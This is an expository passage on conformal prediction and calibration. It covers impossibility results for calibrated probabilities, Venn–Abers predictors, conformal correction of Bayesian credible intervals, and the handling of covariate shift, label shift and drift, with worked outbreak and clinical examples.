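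The ratio to the best candidate, which kept the sets unchanged in the fifth-power example, can be computed without the total. Unlike the posterior, it doesn't necessarily fall when probability is split among more candidates. Suppose one outbreak has ten candidates, the best at 0.19 and the others at 0.09 each, and another has two, at 0.68 and 0.32. The runners-up in both outbreaks have a ratio of about 0.47, so a ratio threshold of 0.4 keeps all ten candidates in the first and both in the second. A posterior threshold of 0.25 keeps none in the first and both in the second. Sets based on the ratio are never empty, because the best candidate always has a ratio of 1. As a result, coverage stays above the target if the best candidate alone is correct more often than the target requires.

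Neither the posterior nor the ratio shows whether the listed causes fit the records well. If the true cause is missing from the list and every listed cause makes the records extremely improbable, one listed cause still has a ratio of 1 and the posteriors still sum to 1. The raw likelihood would show the problem, so it is worth keeping as a separate check. Dividing its logarithm by the number of patients makes outbreaks of different sizes roughly comparable, though the averages will vary more in small outbreaks.

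### Whether the probabilities can have a guarantee of their own

Valid sets leave the probabilities unchecked, so a user might want a guarantee for the probabilities themselves. The main results concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether food caused the outbreak. A natural goal is an interval that, nine times in ten, contains the true probability of "yes" given the ward records, whatever the data distribution. Bengio and colleagues suggest intervals around an inference machine's probabilities with a similar aim.

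Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that such intervals have to be wide. We can see why by imagining two worlds. In one, every outbreak comes from food with probability 0.5, whatever the records contain. In the other, the records fully determine the cause, but the food outbreaks are scattered among the possible records without any pattern. No two outbreaks have identical records, so a thousand files from one world look just like a thousand from the other.

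In the second world the true probability for a new outbreak equals the answer, which is 1 if the cause was food and 0 if it wasn't. Intervals that contain the true probability 90 percent of the time must therefore contain the answer just as often. The procedure can't distinguish the two worlds, so its intervals must also contain the answer 90 percent of the time in the first world, where the true probability is 0.5 and a narrow interval around 0.5 would be ideal. Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.9 there, however many files the user has. If the constant probability were 0.05 instead, the minimum would be 0.25.

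The result requires that no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, which is realistic for ward records. It also requires the intervals to be valid for every distribution. A statistician who assumes that similar records have similar probabilities can average over neighbouring cases and get much narrower intervals. That assumption might be reasonable for hospitals, but we can then trust the intervals only as much as we trust the assumption.

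Calibration is a weaker goal, because it only requires that the stated probability match how often the answer is yes among cases given that probability. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, examined methods that recalibrate a trained model by passing its outputs through a fitted curve. One is temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no question raises both probabilities to the same power and rescales them to sum to one. It could undo the fifth-power error by taking fifth roots. But if the model's errors have some other form, the fitted curve may not correct them.

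Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration all use strictly increasing curves, so cases with different outputs still have different outputs after the correction. If the model's outputs never repeat, the two-worlds argument applies to them just as it did to the records. Gupta and colleagues proved that no such method can guarantee, for every model and distribution, an error that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. At 90 percent confidence, the guaranteed margin cannot be smaller than 0.2.

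An example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows how fragile exact calibration is. An input *X* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes exactly when *X* lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose its output instead rises steadily with *X* from 0.4999 to 0.5001, a change no user would notice. Each output now identifies a single input, for which the answer is certain. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the frequency of "yes" at that exact output, therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5.

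This suggests that the exact measure is part of the problem. The book also describes the distance to calibration, which is the average change needed to make a model perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is tiny, and users can upper-bound it from data without distributional assumptions. According to the book's notes, Okoroafor and colleagues and Rossellini and colleagues (both 2025) explore measures between these two.

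### Binning and Venn–Abers predictors

Binning avoids the impossibility result by making outputs repeat. The user divides the model's outputs into a few ranges and replaces every output in a range with the observed frequency of "yes" among the calibration cases there. Gupta and colleagues proved that for independent, identically distributed cases and *B* bins fixed in advance, the true frequency in every bin differs from the observed one by at most

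√(2*V* ln(3*B*/α) / *N*) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N*,

with probability at least 1 − α. Here *N* is the number of calibration cases in the bin and *V* is the variance of their answers, coded as 0 and 1.

Suppose the investigators divide their 500 files evenly among five bins, and food was the cause in 30 percent of the files in one bin. At 90 percent confidence, the margin for that bin is 0.30, so the true frequency could be from 0 to 0.60. With 5,000 files, the margin falls to 0.06. A guarantee for the average over bins is easier to get. The textbook's bound on the expected calibration error, averaged over calibration sets, is √(*B*/2*n*), or 0.07 for the original 500 files.

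More bins would preserve more of the model's distinctions but leave fewer files in each bin. Binning certifies only the frequency for the group, so an individual outbreak's probability remains unknown. Even a perfectly estimated frequency of 0.30 may be an average over outbreaks with true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50.

Venn–Abers predictors let the data choose the groups. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the model's output rises. The fitted curve consists of flat steps, and the height of each step is the share of "yes" answers among the cases on it. The method proceeds as follows:

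1. Add the new case to the calibration set with the answer "no", fit the curve and read off its value for the new case.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Report the interval between the two values.

Suppose nine earlier outbreaks had exactly the same model output as the new one, and three of them came from food. Suppose also that food was clearly rarer at lower outputs and clearly more common at higher ones. The new case then shares a step with those nine, and the interval runs from 3/10 to 4/10. With 99 such outbreaks, 33 of them from food, it would run from 33/100 to 34/100.

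The guarantee requires only exchangeability and holds for any number of cases. As in full conformal prediction, the fit that uses the true answer treats all *n* + 1 cases alike. The new case is equally likely to be any of the cases on its step, so the chance that its answer is "yes" equals the height of the step. The end of the interval computed with the true answer is therefore perfectly calibrated.

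The guarantee is weaker than it first appears because the user doesn't know which end of the interval is the calibrated one. An interval from 0 to 1 would always satisfy it, because the end that belongs to the true answer would equal that answer. As with conformal sets, the guarantee holds even when the output is useless, so the user has to check the width to see whether the model has contributed anything. A narrow interval gives a close estimate of a calibrated probability, but that probability describes the frequency in a group of cases and may differ from the true probability for this outbreak.

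## Bayesian predictions corrected to reach their stated coverage

A Bayesian model can produce prediction sets without calibration cases. For example, it can return an interval for a patient's blood pressure next year that holds 80 percent of the model's predictive probability. If the model is wrong, such intervals may contain the true value more or less than 80 percent of the time. Conformal prediction can correct them to reach the stated level even then, and a good model still helps to keep them short.

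### Why credible intervals miss their stated level

A Bayesian prediction averages over the unknown parameters of the model. Write θ for these parameters and *f*(*y* | *x*, θ) for the probability density of the outcome *y* given the input *x* and the parameters. The posterior predictive density is

p(*y* | *x*, data) = ∫ *f*(*y* | *x*, θ) π(θ | data) dθ,

where π(θ | data) is the posterior for the parameters. If the prior matches how parameter values arise and the likelihood matches how outcomes arise, credible intervals taken from this density contain the outcome at the stated rate, averaged over the prior. If either is wrong, the rate can be too low or too high.

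Suppose a model predicts the average outcome well but assumes that individual outcomes vary around it with half their true standard deviation. Its 80 percent interval extends 1.28 assumed standard deviations to each side, or 0.64 true standard deviations, so coverage is 48 percent. If the model assumes twice the true standard deviation, coverage is 99 percent. More data would usually fix this if the model can learn the standard deviation, but not if the model holds it fixed or its prior gives almost no probability to the true value.

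Aditi and Becker (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation*, show the effect of other wrong assumptions. Fidelity measures how close the state that a quantum device prepares is to the intended one. Their Bayesian model assumed that every state lay on a line between two fixed states, and they broke this assumption by mixing in up to 10 percent of another state. Without the mixing, the model's 90 percent intervals reached their stated coverage and were shorter than conformal ones. As the share of the other state grew, coverage kept falling, but the intervals did not get longer. Conformal intervals around a neural network's predictions stayed at or slightly above 90 percent coverage. The network's training and calibration data included these mixtures, which the Bayesian model did not allow for. Aditi and Becker anticipate the objection that this makes the comparison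 unfair and reply that it is "exactly the point", because the noise in real devices is often too complicated to model but still affects the calibration data.

### Scoring outcomes by their predictive density

To correct a Bayesian model, we can use the negative of its posterior predictive density as the nonconformity score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the resulting set has the same form as the one a Bayesian would use, since both contain every outcome whose density exceeds some threshold. The conformal method sets that threshold from the scores of cases whose outcomes are known, while a Bayesian who trusted the model would set it from the model's probabilities.

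Full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate value, is especially slow for Bayesian models. Most have no closed formula for the posterior, so software draws parameter values from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of values in proportion to its posterior probability. In one of the tests below, a single fit took about 22 seconds, so refitting for 100 candidate values for each of 133 patients would have taken about 81 hours.

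Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, avoid the refits by reusing the draws from the first fit. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after adding a new case (*x*, *y*) is proportional to the prior, times the likelihoods of the *n* known cases, times *f*(*y* | *x*, θ). All but the last factor make up the old posterior, so

π(θ | data and (*x*, *y*)) ∝ π(θ | data) · *f*(*y* | *x*, θ).

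The old draws therefore represent the new posterior if each gets a weight proportional to the density it assigns to the candidate. This is a form of importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to compute averages over another. Fong and Holmes call their version "add-one-in":

1. Draw parameter values θ(1), …, θ(*T*) from the posterior given the *n* known cases.
2. For a candidate *y*, give draw *t* the weight *w*(*t*) = *f*(*y* | *x*, θ(*t*)) / Σ *f*(*y* | *x*, θ(*s*)), where the sum runs over all *T* draws.
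3. Compute the predictive density of every case, including the new one, as Σ *w*(*t*) *f*(*y*(*i*) | *x*(*i*), θ(*t*)).
4. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of the *n* + 1 densities are no larger than its own.

Suppose the only parameter is the share of outbreaks that come from food, and three draws from its posterior are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average probability of food is then 0.40. For the candidate "food", the draws get weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which raises the probability to 0.47. It should rise, because the candidate counts as one more food outbreak in the data. The method also gives every earlier food outbreak this new probability, so it treats old and new cases alike.

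The method also handles tuning correctly. Many regressions shrink their coefficients with a penalty, and users often choose its strength by testing several values on the known cases. If they do this before applying full conformal prediction, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new case has no part in the choice. A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the penalty's strength, which the weights then update for every candidate.

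### Monte Carlo error in the guarantee

The coverage guarantee for full conformal prediction is exact only if the new case influences the fit as much as every other case, and weighted draws achieve this only approximately. With a single draw, the weight would be 1 for every candidate, so the new case would have no influence. The known cases would have helped determine the draw, so they would tend to fit better than the new one, and coverage would probably fall below the target. This asymmetry disappears as the number of draws grows.

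Even thousands of draws may be too few if the candidate would change the posterior a lot, because a handful of draws then carry nearly all the weight. Users can check for this with the effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*(*t*)², which equals *T* when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Fong and Holmes found it large enough in the example they examined, though it fell faster for outlying candidates when the prior was bad. Adding a case usually narrows the posterior, so the old draws already cover the region where the new one lies. Removing a case is riskier, because the weights are then proportional to 1/*f* and can become very large.

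For numerical outcomes, testing only a grid of candidate values also introduces an error. In Fong and Holmes's tests with 100 grid values, this error changed average coverage by at most 0.008.

The split method fits the model once, and the draws from that fit define a fixed score function. Monte Carlo error can therefore make the sets larger without invalidating their coverage.

### Tests with good and bad priors

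Fong and Holmes compared Bayesian and conformal sets at a target coverage of 0.80. Their main test used records of 442 diabetes patients, each with ten measurements and a disease progression score scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time fitting a linear regression to 70 percent and testing it on the rest. The table also includes results for Boston house prices and for tumours classed as benign or malignant. Size is the average length of an interval or, for tumours, the average number of labels in a set.

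| Test | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian size | Conformal coverage | Conformal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, reasonable prior | 0.806 | 1.84 | 0.808 | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior favours very small scatter | 0.563 | 1.14 | 0.809 | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior forces coefficients towards zero | 0.779 | 2.56 | 0.809 | 2.60 |
| Boston house prices | 0.860 | 1.35 | 0.800 | 1.12 |
| Breast tumours | 0.990 | 1.06 | 0.812 | 0.81 |

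The drop in coverage to 0.563 is about what we would expect from the length of the intervals. An 80 percent interval under a normal curve is 2.56 standard deviations long, so a length of 1.14 implies that the model's standard deviation was about 0.44, compared with about 0.72 under the reasonable prior. If 0.72 is right, intervals of length 1.14 should contain the outcome about 57 percent of the time.

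The correction lengthened these intervals to 1.87, the same length as the conformal intervals under the reasonable prior. The lengths can match because the bad prior mainly affected the scatter. In a normal model with equal scatter for all patients, whatever the scatter is, the density falls with distance from the prediction, so ranking outcomes by density still ranks them by distance.

The other bad prior forced the coefficients so close to zero that the model almost ignored the ten measurements, and conformal prediction could not correct for this. Coverage was again 0.809, but the intervals were 2.60 long, about the same as if the user had predicted the average for every patient.

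For house prices, even a reasonable prior gave intervals that were too long. Fong and Holmes attribute this to a few very large errors, which a normal curve can fit only by widening everywhere. The correction shortened the intervals by 17 percent.

They also simulated five groups with ten training cases each. The Bayesian model gave each group its own regression line but assumed the same scatter in all of them, which it estimated at about 1.3. The actual scatter differed between groups. The conformal method ranked each new case only against the cases in its own group.

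| Group | True scatter | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian length | Conformal coverage | Conformal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.826 | 3.65 | 0.786 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.522 | 3.61 | 0.812 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.974 | 3.59 | 0.824 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.000 | 3.57 | 0.836 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.826 | 3.61 | 0.796 | 3.47 |
| All | | 0.830 | 3.61 | 0.811 | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals missed nearly half the outcomes in group 2 and none in group 4. These errors happened to cancel out, so the intervals look fine if you read only the bottom row. The correction doubled the interval length in group 2 and cut it by two thirds in group 4.

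When the scatter was the same in every group, both methods came close to 0.80 coverage. The conformal method's protection against unequal scatter was unnecessary here, and it made the intervals 13 percent longer on average, 3.13 against 2.77. The drawback is greater in very small groups. Fong and Holmes also looked at radon levels in 919 Minnesota homes, where about half of the 85 counties had four measurements or fewer. For a county with four measurements, the conformal interval is unbounded at any coverage target above 80 percent.

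### What an empty set means

In the tumour test, the credible sets contained the true label 99 percent of the time, against a target of 80 percent. This can happen even when the model's probabilities are correct, because a credible set has to contain at least one label. If the model assigns 99.9 percent probability to a tumour being malignant, the smallest set that reaches 80 percent has a probability of 99.9 percent.

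Conformal sets can get closer to 80 percent coverage because they can be empty. On average, 18.6 percent of them were empty, and the rest contained a single label, which was wrong 0.2 percent of the time. Coverage was therefore 0.814 × 0.998, or 0.812. The model's credible sets show that its first choice was right for at least 93 percent of the tumours, so always including that choice would overshoot the target.

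The sets become empty where the model is least certain. Suppose that there are two labels and that the split method includes a label in the set if its probability is at least *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a tumour with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an empty set. With *t* = 0.3, which a stricter coverage target might require, it gets both labels. The empty set here reflects the model's uncertainty between the two diagnoses, although it can look like a confident rejection of both.

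Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the model's probability when a set is empty. In the tumour data, these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a similar test with 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, 7 percent of the sets were empty, and the model's probabilities for those cases clustered around 0.5. A doctor would probably want to know whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.85, which an empty set does not show.

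Sadinle and colleagues suggest a higher coverage target for such cases. At 95 percent, say, far fewer tumours would get empty sets, and those with uncertain diagnoses might get both labels, which is easier to act on than an empty set. A set becomes empty once α reaches the largest p-value of any label, so this p-value shows how close the set is to being empty. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk introduced it in 1999 as the "credibility". A low credibility means that the case would look unusual under every label, perhaps because the training data did not contain that kind of tumour.

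### The smallest sets for a given prior

The predictive density is a natural score. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, proves that among nonparametric procedures with the same coverage under every distribution, full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as its score has the smallest expected set size, averaged over a prior on the data distribution. Hoff averages over a prior because no procedure gives the smallest sets for every distribution. The prior gives more weight to the distributions the user considers plausible.

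We can see why in the case without inputs, where the data are *n* + 1 numbers and the last one is new. If we know the numbers but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Hoff's conditions imply that a procedure with exact coverage must cover a share 1 − α of them, where covering a number means that the prediction set would have contained it if it had been the new one. The remaining choice is which numbers to leave out.

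Covering a number *z* makes the set larger. The procedure computes this set from the other *n* numbers, so in the prior-averaged size, the cost of covering *z* is proportional to *m*(others), the probability density of those *n* numbers averaged over the prior. The rules of probability give

*m*(all *n* + 1 numbers) = *m*(others) · p(*z* | others).

The left side is the same whichever number is new, so the penalty for covering *z* is proportional to 1/p(*z* | others). The procedure should therefore leave out the numbers with the lowest predictive density, as full conformal prediction does with this score.

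This proof scores each case by its density under a model fitted to all the others. Add-one-in sampling includes the scored case in the fit and is not optimal in general. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) reviews when the difference matters. Both versions give the same sets for a normal model with the standard priors, but they can differ for a binomial model. The optimal version can also reuse old draws, but it needs separate weights for every known case. Calculating these weights involves dividing by that case's own likelihood, which makes them less stable.

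The optimality also depends on the prior. Coverage holds under any prior, but with a bad one the sets are small on average only for distributions that do not occur. Deliu and Liseo tested this on 20 simulated observations, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a true success rate of 0.7. With a prior chosen to be uninformative, ordinary credible sets reached their 90 percent coverage target and the conformal sets had no clear advantage. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the credible sets' coverage fell below 90 percent. The conformal sets' coverage stayed above 90 percent, but the sets became larger. They were smallest when the prior mean was near 0.7.

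### Sets in several pieces

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on an outcome whose density has two equally likely peaks, 4 units apart, with a scatter of 0.4 around each. Ordinary split conformal prediction, with distance from the predicted mean as its score, gave intervals with an average length of 4.82. The new method reduced the average total length to 2.07 by returning two short intervals and leaving out the gap between them.

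These lengths are close to the shortest possible. The shortest single interval that contains 80 percent of such outcomes has a length of 4.67, because it has to span the gap between the peaks. Two intervals around the peaks have a total length of only 2.05. The ordinary intervals were longer and also had lower coverage in this test, at 76.0 percent against 82.6 percent for the new method.

Bayesian Conformal Prediction chooses the threshold that minimises average set size, subject to a PAC-style guarantee that coverage reaches the target for most calibration sets. But a lower threshold on a nonconformity score always gives smaller sets, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that meets the guarantee, as Wu and colleagues prove. An earlier method that used the same kind of density score reached an average size of 2.06. The improvement over 4.82 therefore comes almost entirely from the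 score rather than the optimisation.

Wu and colleagues' results on photographs support the same conclusion. With 200 possible labels, their new method returned 40 labels on average, compared with 123 for ordinary split conformal prediction. With a simpler score based on the network's highest output, their method returned 125.

They also repeated the diabetes test. Under the bad prior, average coverage was 49.2 percent for credible intervals and 80.0 percent for their method. The second figure matches the target but looks too low for their stated guarantee, which requires at least 80 percent coverage for four in five calibration sets. With about 77 patients in each calibration set, average coverage would have to be about 84 percent by the Beta formula.

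### Conformal prediction as an estimated integral

The earlier method in that comparison comes from Snell and Griffiths's *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), which interprets conformal prediction in Bayesian terms rather than using it to correct a Bayesian model. Quadrature means estimating a function's integral from its values at a few points, and Bayesian quadrature gives a probability distribution for the integral.

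The integral here is the average loss on future cases. Suppose we line up all possible cases by their loss, from smallest to largest, along a line of length 1. The average loss is the area under the resulting curve. The *n* calibration cases show the height of the curve at *n* points, but not where on the line these points lie. They divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, and for independent cases every way of dividing it is equally likely. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. To be safe, the method assumes that the loss throughout each gap is as high as at its upper end, and that in the last gap it is as high as it can be. This gives an upper bound on the average loss,

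*L*⁺ = Σ *U*(*i*) ℓ(*i*),

where the *U*(*i*) are the random gap lengths and the ℓ(*i*) are the sorted losses, with the largest possible loss added at the end.

When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, *L*⁺ is the total length of *m* + 1 gaps, where *m* is the number of the *n* calibration cases that miss at a given threshold. Its mean is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Choosing the lowest threshold at which this mean is at most α gives the same rule as split conformal prediction. The hospital with 19 files used the 18th smallest score as its threshold, so one file missed and the mean is 2/20, or 10 percent.

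The whole distribution of the bound *L*⁺ is more informative than its mean. For the hospital it is Beta(2, 18), so the bound has about a 42 percent probability of exceeding 10 percent. The share of calibration sets with coverage below 90 percent is the same. That frequentist calculation considers many draws of 19 files, whereas Snell and Griffiths treat the 19 files as given and the loss as uncertain. A user who finds 42 percent too high can require that *L*⁺ stay below α with, say, 95 percent probability, which leads to a PAC-style guarantee.

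### What a Bayesian gains and gives up

Given the data and the model, an 80 percent credible interval has an 80 percent probability of containing a particular patient's outcome. The conformal guarantee only describes the procedure, so a Bayesian who adopts the correction gives up that probability in return for a guarantee about how often the intervals contain the outcome over repeated use.

The frequency's advantage is that people can check it. A hospital can count how many of its intervals contained the outcome, but no count can refute a statement of personal belief about a single patient. Fong and Holmes accept this argument but still find the Bayesian statement more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, because decisions concern the data actually observed. However, they note that it requires a correct model. Deliu and Liseo are more critical, calling it "a form of misrepresentation"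 to attach probabilities to intervals that lack long-run validity. They add that clinical trials under the US Food and Drug Administration must control their error rates even if the design is Bayesian.

Fong and Holmes recommend reporting both intervals, which seems sensible because comparing them helps the user judge the model. In the diabetes test, the user would have seen a Bayesian length of 1.14 beside a conformal length of 1.87 and known that something was wrong with the model. If the two lengths are similar, the user has some reason to trust the model's other outputs, though errors can cancel on average, as they did in the grouped simulation.

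The correction leaves the model unchanged, so the diabetes model under the bad prior still estimated the scatter at about 0.44. Nor does the correction give a set for the scatter, because the scatter is a parameter and the calibration cases record only outcomes.

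## Exchangeability and what happens when it fails

Fong and Holmes randomly divided their patients into training and test cases, so the two groups were exchangeable by design. A hospital can't randomly mix next winter's outbreaks with past ones. If the new outbreaks differ from the old ones, the threshold still has the correct rank among the old scores, but a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among them.

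### A threshold from easier cases

Suppose the scores of the true answers in the calibration cases follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a score exceeds *t* with probability e^(−*t*). With many calibration cases, the threshold for 90 percent coverage is close to ln 10, or 2.303. In the new cases the model fits worse, and the scores of the true answers have mean 2. Coverage is then

1 − e^(−2.303/2) = 1 − 1/√10 = 0.684.

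The sets miss about 32 percent of the true answers, not the 10 percent the user accepted. A threshold of 4.605 would have restored 90 percent coverage. If the mean had instead fallen to 0.5, coverage would be 99 percent and the sets would be larger than necessary.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Here the difference is largest for a score of at most 1.386, which has probability 0.75 under the old distribution and 0.50 under the new one, so the distance is 0.25. Coverage is the probability of a score below the threshold, so it can fall by at most 0.25. This guarantees coverage of at least 65 percent, not far below the actual 68 percent. But the user has to know the distance, and cannot estimate it from the calibration scores because they all come from before the change.

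### Drift, new populations and self-chosen data

Data that arrive over time are the most familiar case in which exchangeability fails. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues applied ordinary conformal prediction to Australian electricity-use records with a coverage target of 90 percent. Coverage fell far below the target over a long stretch of the data.

A change of population can suddenly have the same effect, for example if a group of nursing homes starts using a hospital's threshold. The model itself can also cause the shift, if its outputs determine which cases are examined next or if it behaves differently during testing.

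Not every change in the data affects coverage. A commenter on a statistics blog who works with health insurance claims wrote that he had expected Covid to disrupt his conformal intervals but found that it did not. This anecdote is plausible because coverage depends on the distribution of the scores. If patients' records change but the model's errors stay about as large as before, the old threshold still gives about the intended coverage.

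### Weighting by a density ratio

Some shifts change only which inputs occur. Under covariate shift, the inputs have a new distribution but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the coverage guarantee in this case. Their method gives every calibration case a weight based on the density ratio

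*w*(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_old(*x*),

which is how much more common the input is in the new population than in the old one. For a new input *x*, calibration case *i* gets the share

*w*(*x*(*i*)) / (*w*(*x*(1)) + … + *w*(*x*(*n*)) + *w*(*x*)).

The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it have shares totaling at least 1 − α. The new case's own share is assigned to an infinite score. If all the ratios are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

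The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we see all *n* + 1 cases but don't know which is the new one. If it is case *i*, the joint density of the data is the new density of case *i* times the old densities of all the others. This equals the product of all the old densities, which is the same for every *i*, times the ratio *w*(*x*(*i*)). The probability that case *i* is the new one is therefore proportional to *w*(*x*(*i*)), and the weighted threshold weights each case's score by this probability.

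Suppose 80 percent of the calibration outbreaks happened in hospitals and 20 percent in nursing homes, and the scores are exponential with mean 1 in hospitals and mean 2 in nursing homes. The shares are reversed in the new population, so each hospital file gets a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each nursing-home file gets 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| | Threshold | Coverage in hospitals | Coverage in nursing homes | Coverage in the new population |
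|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 2.77 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Weighted | 4.22 | 98.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |

Weighting makes the threshold less stable because a few files now largely determine it. With 1,000 files, the effective sample size is about 308, calculated from the weights in the same way as for posterior draws. Some inputs may be so rare among the files that the method cannot exclude any outcome. With 1,000 files whose ratios average 1 and a coverage target of 90 percent, this happens when the new input's ratio exceeds 111.

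Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and drew the test cases so that some inputs were over-represented. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2 percent coverage. Weighting with the true ratio raised the average to 90.8 percent. Coverage varied more between splits than it had without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

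In practice the true ratio is unknown, but it can be estimated without any true answers for the new cases, by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input the probability *c* of being new, the estimated ratio is *c*/(1 − *c*), up to a constant that cancels. On the wing data, two different classifiers both led to coverage of 91.0 percent. This was an easy test, because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumed. The other classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities.

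Ward records and scientific papers have far more than five dimensions, and estimating a ratio between two distributions of long texts would be much harder. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a shortcut for shifts driven by a simple factor. For example, if only the mix of hospitals and nursing homes has changed, and records within each kind of institution are distributed as before, the ratio for a whole record equals the ratio for its kind of institution.

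### From settled questions to open ones

A model that ranks scientific hypotheses can be calibrated only on questions with known answers, but its users mostly care about open ones. The two groups probably differ in several ways. For example, scientists tend to settle questions for which good evidence is available, and many of these would be easier for a model. This resembles covariate shift, which weighting the settled questions could in principle correct. But the weights are based on density ratios, which must be finite, so weighting can't correct the shift if some kinds of open question have never been settled.

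The weighting correction fails if the answer itself affects whether a question gets settled. Suppose there are 100 outbreaks with indistinguishable ward records, half caused by bacteria in food and half by a virus. The laboratory's test is better for the bacteria than for the virus, so it confirms 40 of the food outbreaks and 10 of the viral ones. A model trained on the confirmed outbreaks assigns food a probability of 0.8. Conformal prediction calibrated on confirmed outbreaks with a coverage target of 75 percent then returns the set {food}, which is correct for 80 percent of the confirmed outbreaks but only 20 percent of the unconfirmed ones. Weighting by the records doesn't change this, because the records are the same in both groups.

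This example shows label shift, in which the distribution of answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a weighted method for this too, with ratios that depend on the answer. Food outbreaks would get a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and viral ones 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the set would include both causes. But to calculate these ratios, the investigators would have to know that 80 percent of the open outbreaks are viral, which is more or less what they are trying to find out.

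A language model's training data probably includes the answers to many settled questions, so calibrating on those questions makes the threshold too low for open ones, just as training on the calibration files would. Calibrating on questions that scientists settled after the training data ended would avoid this, but such questions are few, and those settled quickly may again be the easy ones.

### Fixed weights and a bound on the lost coverage

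A user may suspect a shift without being able to describe it. Barber and colleagues let the user choose a weight *w*(*i*) between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, with larger weights for cases that are probably more like the new one. The new case gets a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ *w*(*i*) *d*(*i*) / (1 + Σ *w*(*j*)).

Here *d*(*i*) is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of *n* + 1 scores and its distribution after calibration case *i* and the new case are swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, every *d*(*i*) is zero and the full guarantee holds with any weights. The bound requires no assumption about the data, but it is useful only if the distances are small where the weights are large.

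For independent cases, *d*(*i*) is at most 2*D*(*i*) − *D*(*i*)², where *D*(*i*) is the distance between the distributions of case *i* and the new case. In the exponential example *D* is 0.25, so *d* can be as large as 0.4375 and the bound guarantees only about 46 percent coverage. The earlier argument gave 65 percent because it changed only the new score, whereas a swap changes two scores. The looser bound also applies when calibration cases differ from or depend on one another.

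The weights help most when the data drift slowly. Suppose 1,000 independent files arrived one after another, and the distance between a file and the new case is 0.0005 times the number of steps between them. A user who multiplies the weight by a constant ρ for each step back in time gets these guarantees at a 90 percent target:

| Weights | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
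| All equal | 48% | 1,000 |
| ρ = 0.99 | 81% | 199 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 88% | 39 |

Faster decay protects better against drift but uses fewer files, which makes the threshold less stable. If ρ is below 0.9, the new case has more than a tenth of the total weight, so every set contains every possible answer. On the electricity data, Barber and colleagues' method kept coverage close to 90 percent throughout the period when the ordinary method failed.

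They argue that a rough idea of the shift, such as that recent cases are more relevant, is enough to choose the weights. This seems right for drift, but a sudden change leaves every old case equally far from the new one. In the exponential example, weights can improve the guarantee only by giving the new case so much weight that the sets become uninformative.

### Data that a model chooses for itself

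Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any data with a joint density *f*, however the cases depend on one another. As before, imagine that we see the *n* + 1 cases but not their order. The probability that case *i* came last is

Σ *f*(orders with case *i* last) / Σ *f*(all orders),

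and these probabilities replace the weights. Under exchangeability all orders have the same density and each case gets 1/(*n* + 1). Under covariate shift the formula reduces to density ratios.

Prinster and colleagues stress that the method is impractical in its general form. Even 19 files require a sum over 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, orders. The user must also know how *f* changes with the order of the cases. Someone who knew *f* completely could calculate each answer's probability directly and would hardly need conformal prediction.

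The theorem is more useful as a recipe for handling particular kinds of data, especially data that an AI system collects for itself. Suppose a laboratory has measured some randomly chosen proteins, and a model then selects the next one for its high predicted activity. That protein is not a random choice, and the model may be less accurate for unusual proteins. Each result also influences the next choice, so the shift can grow from round to round.

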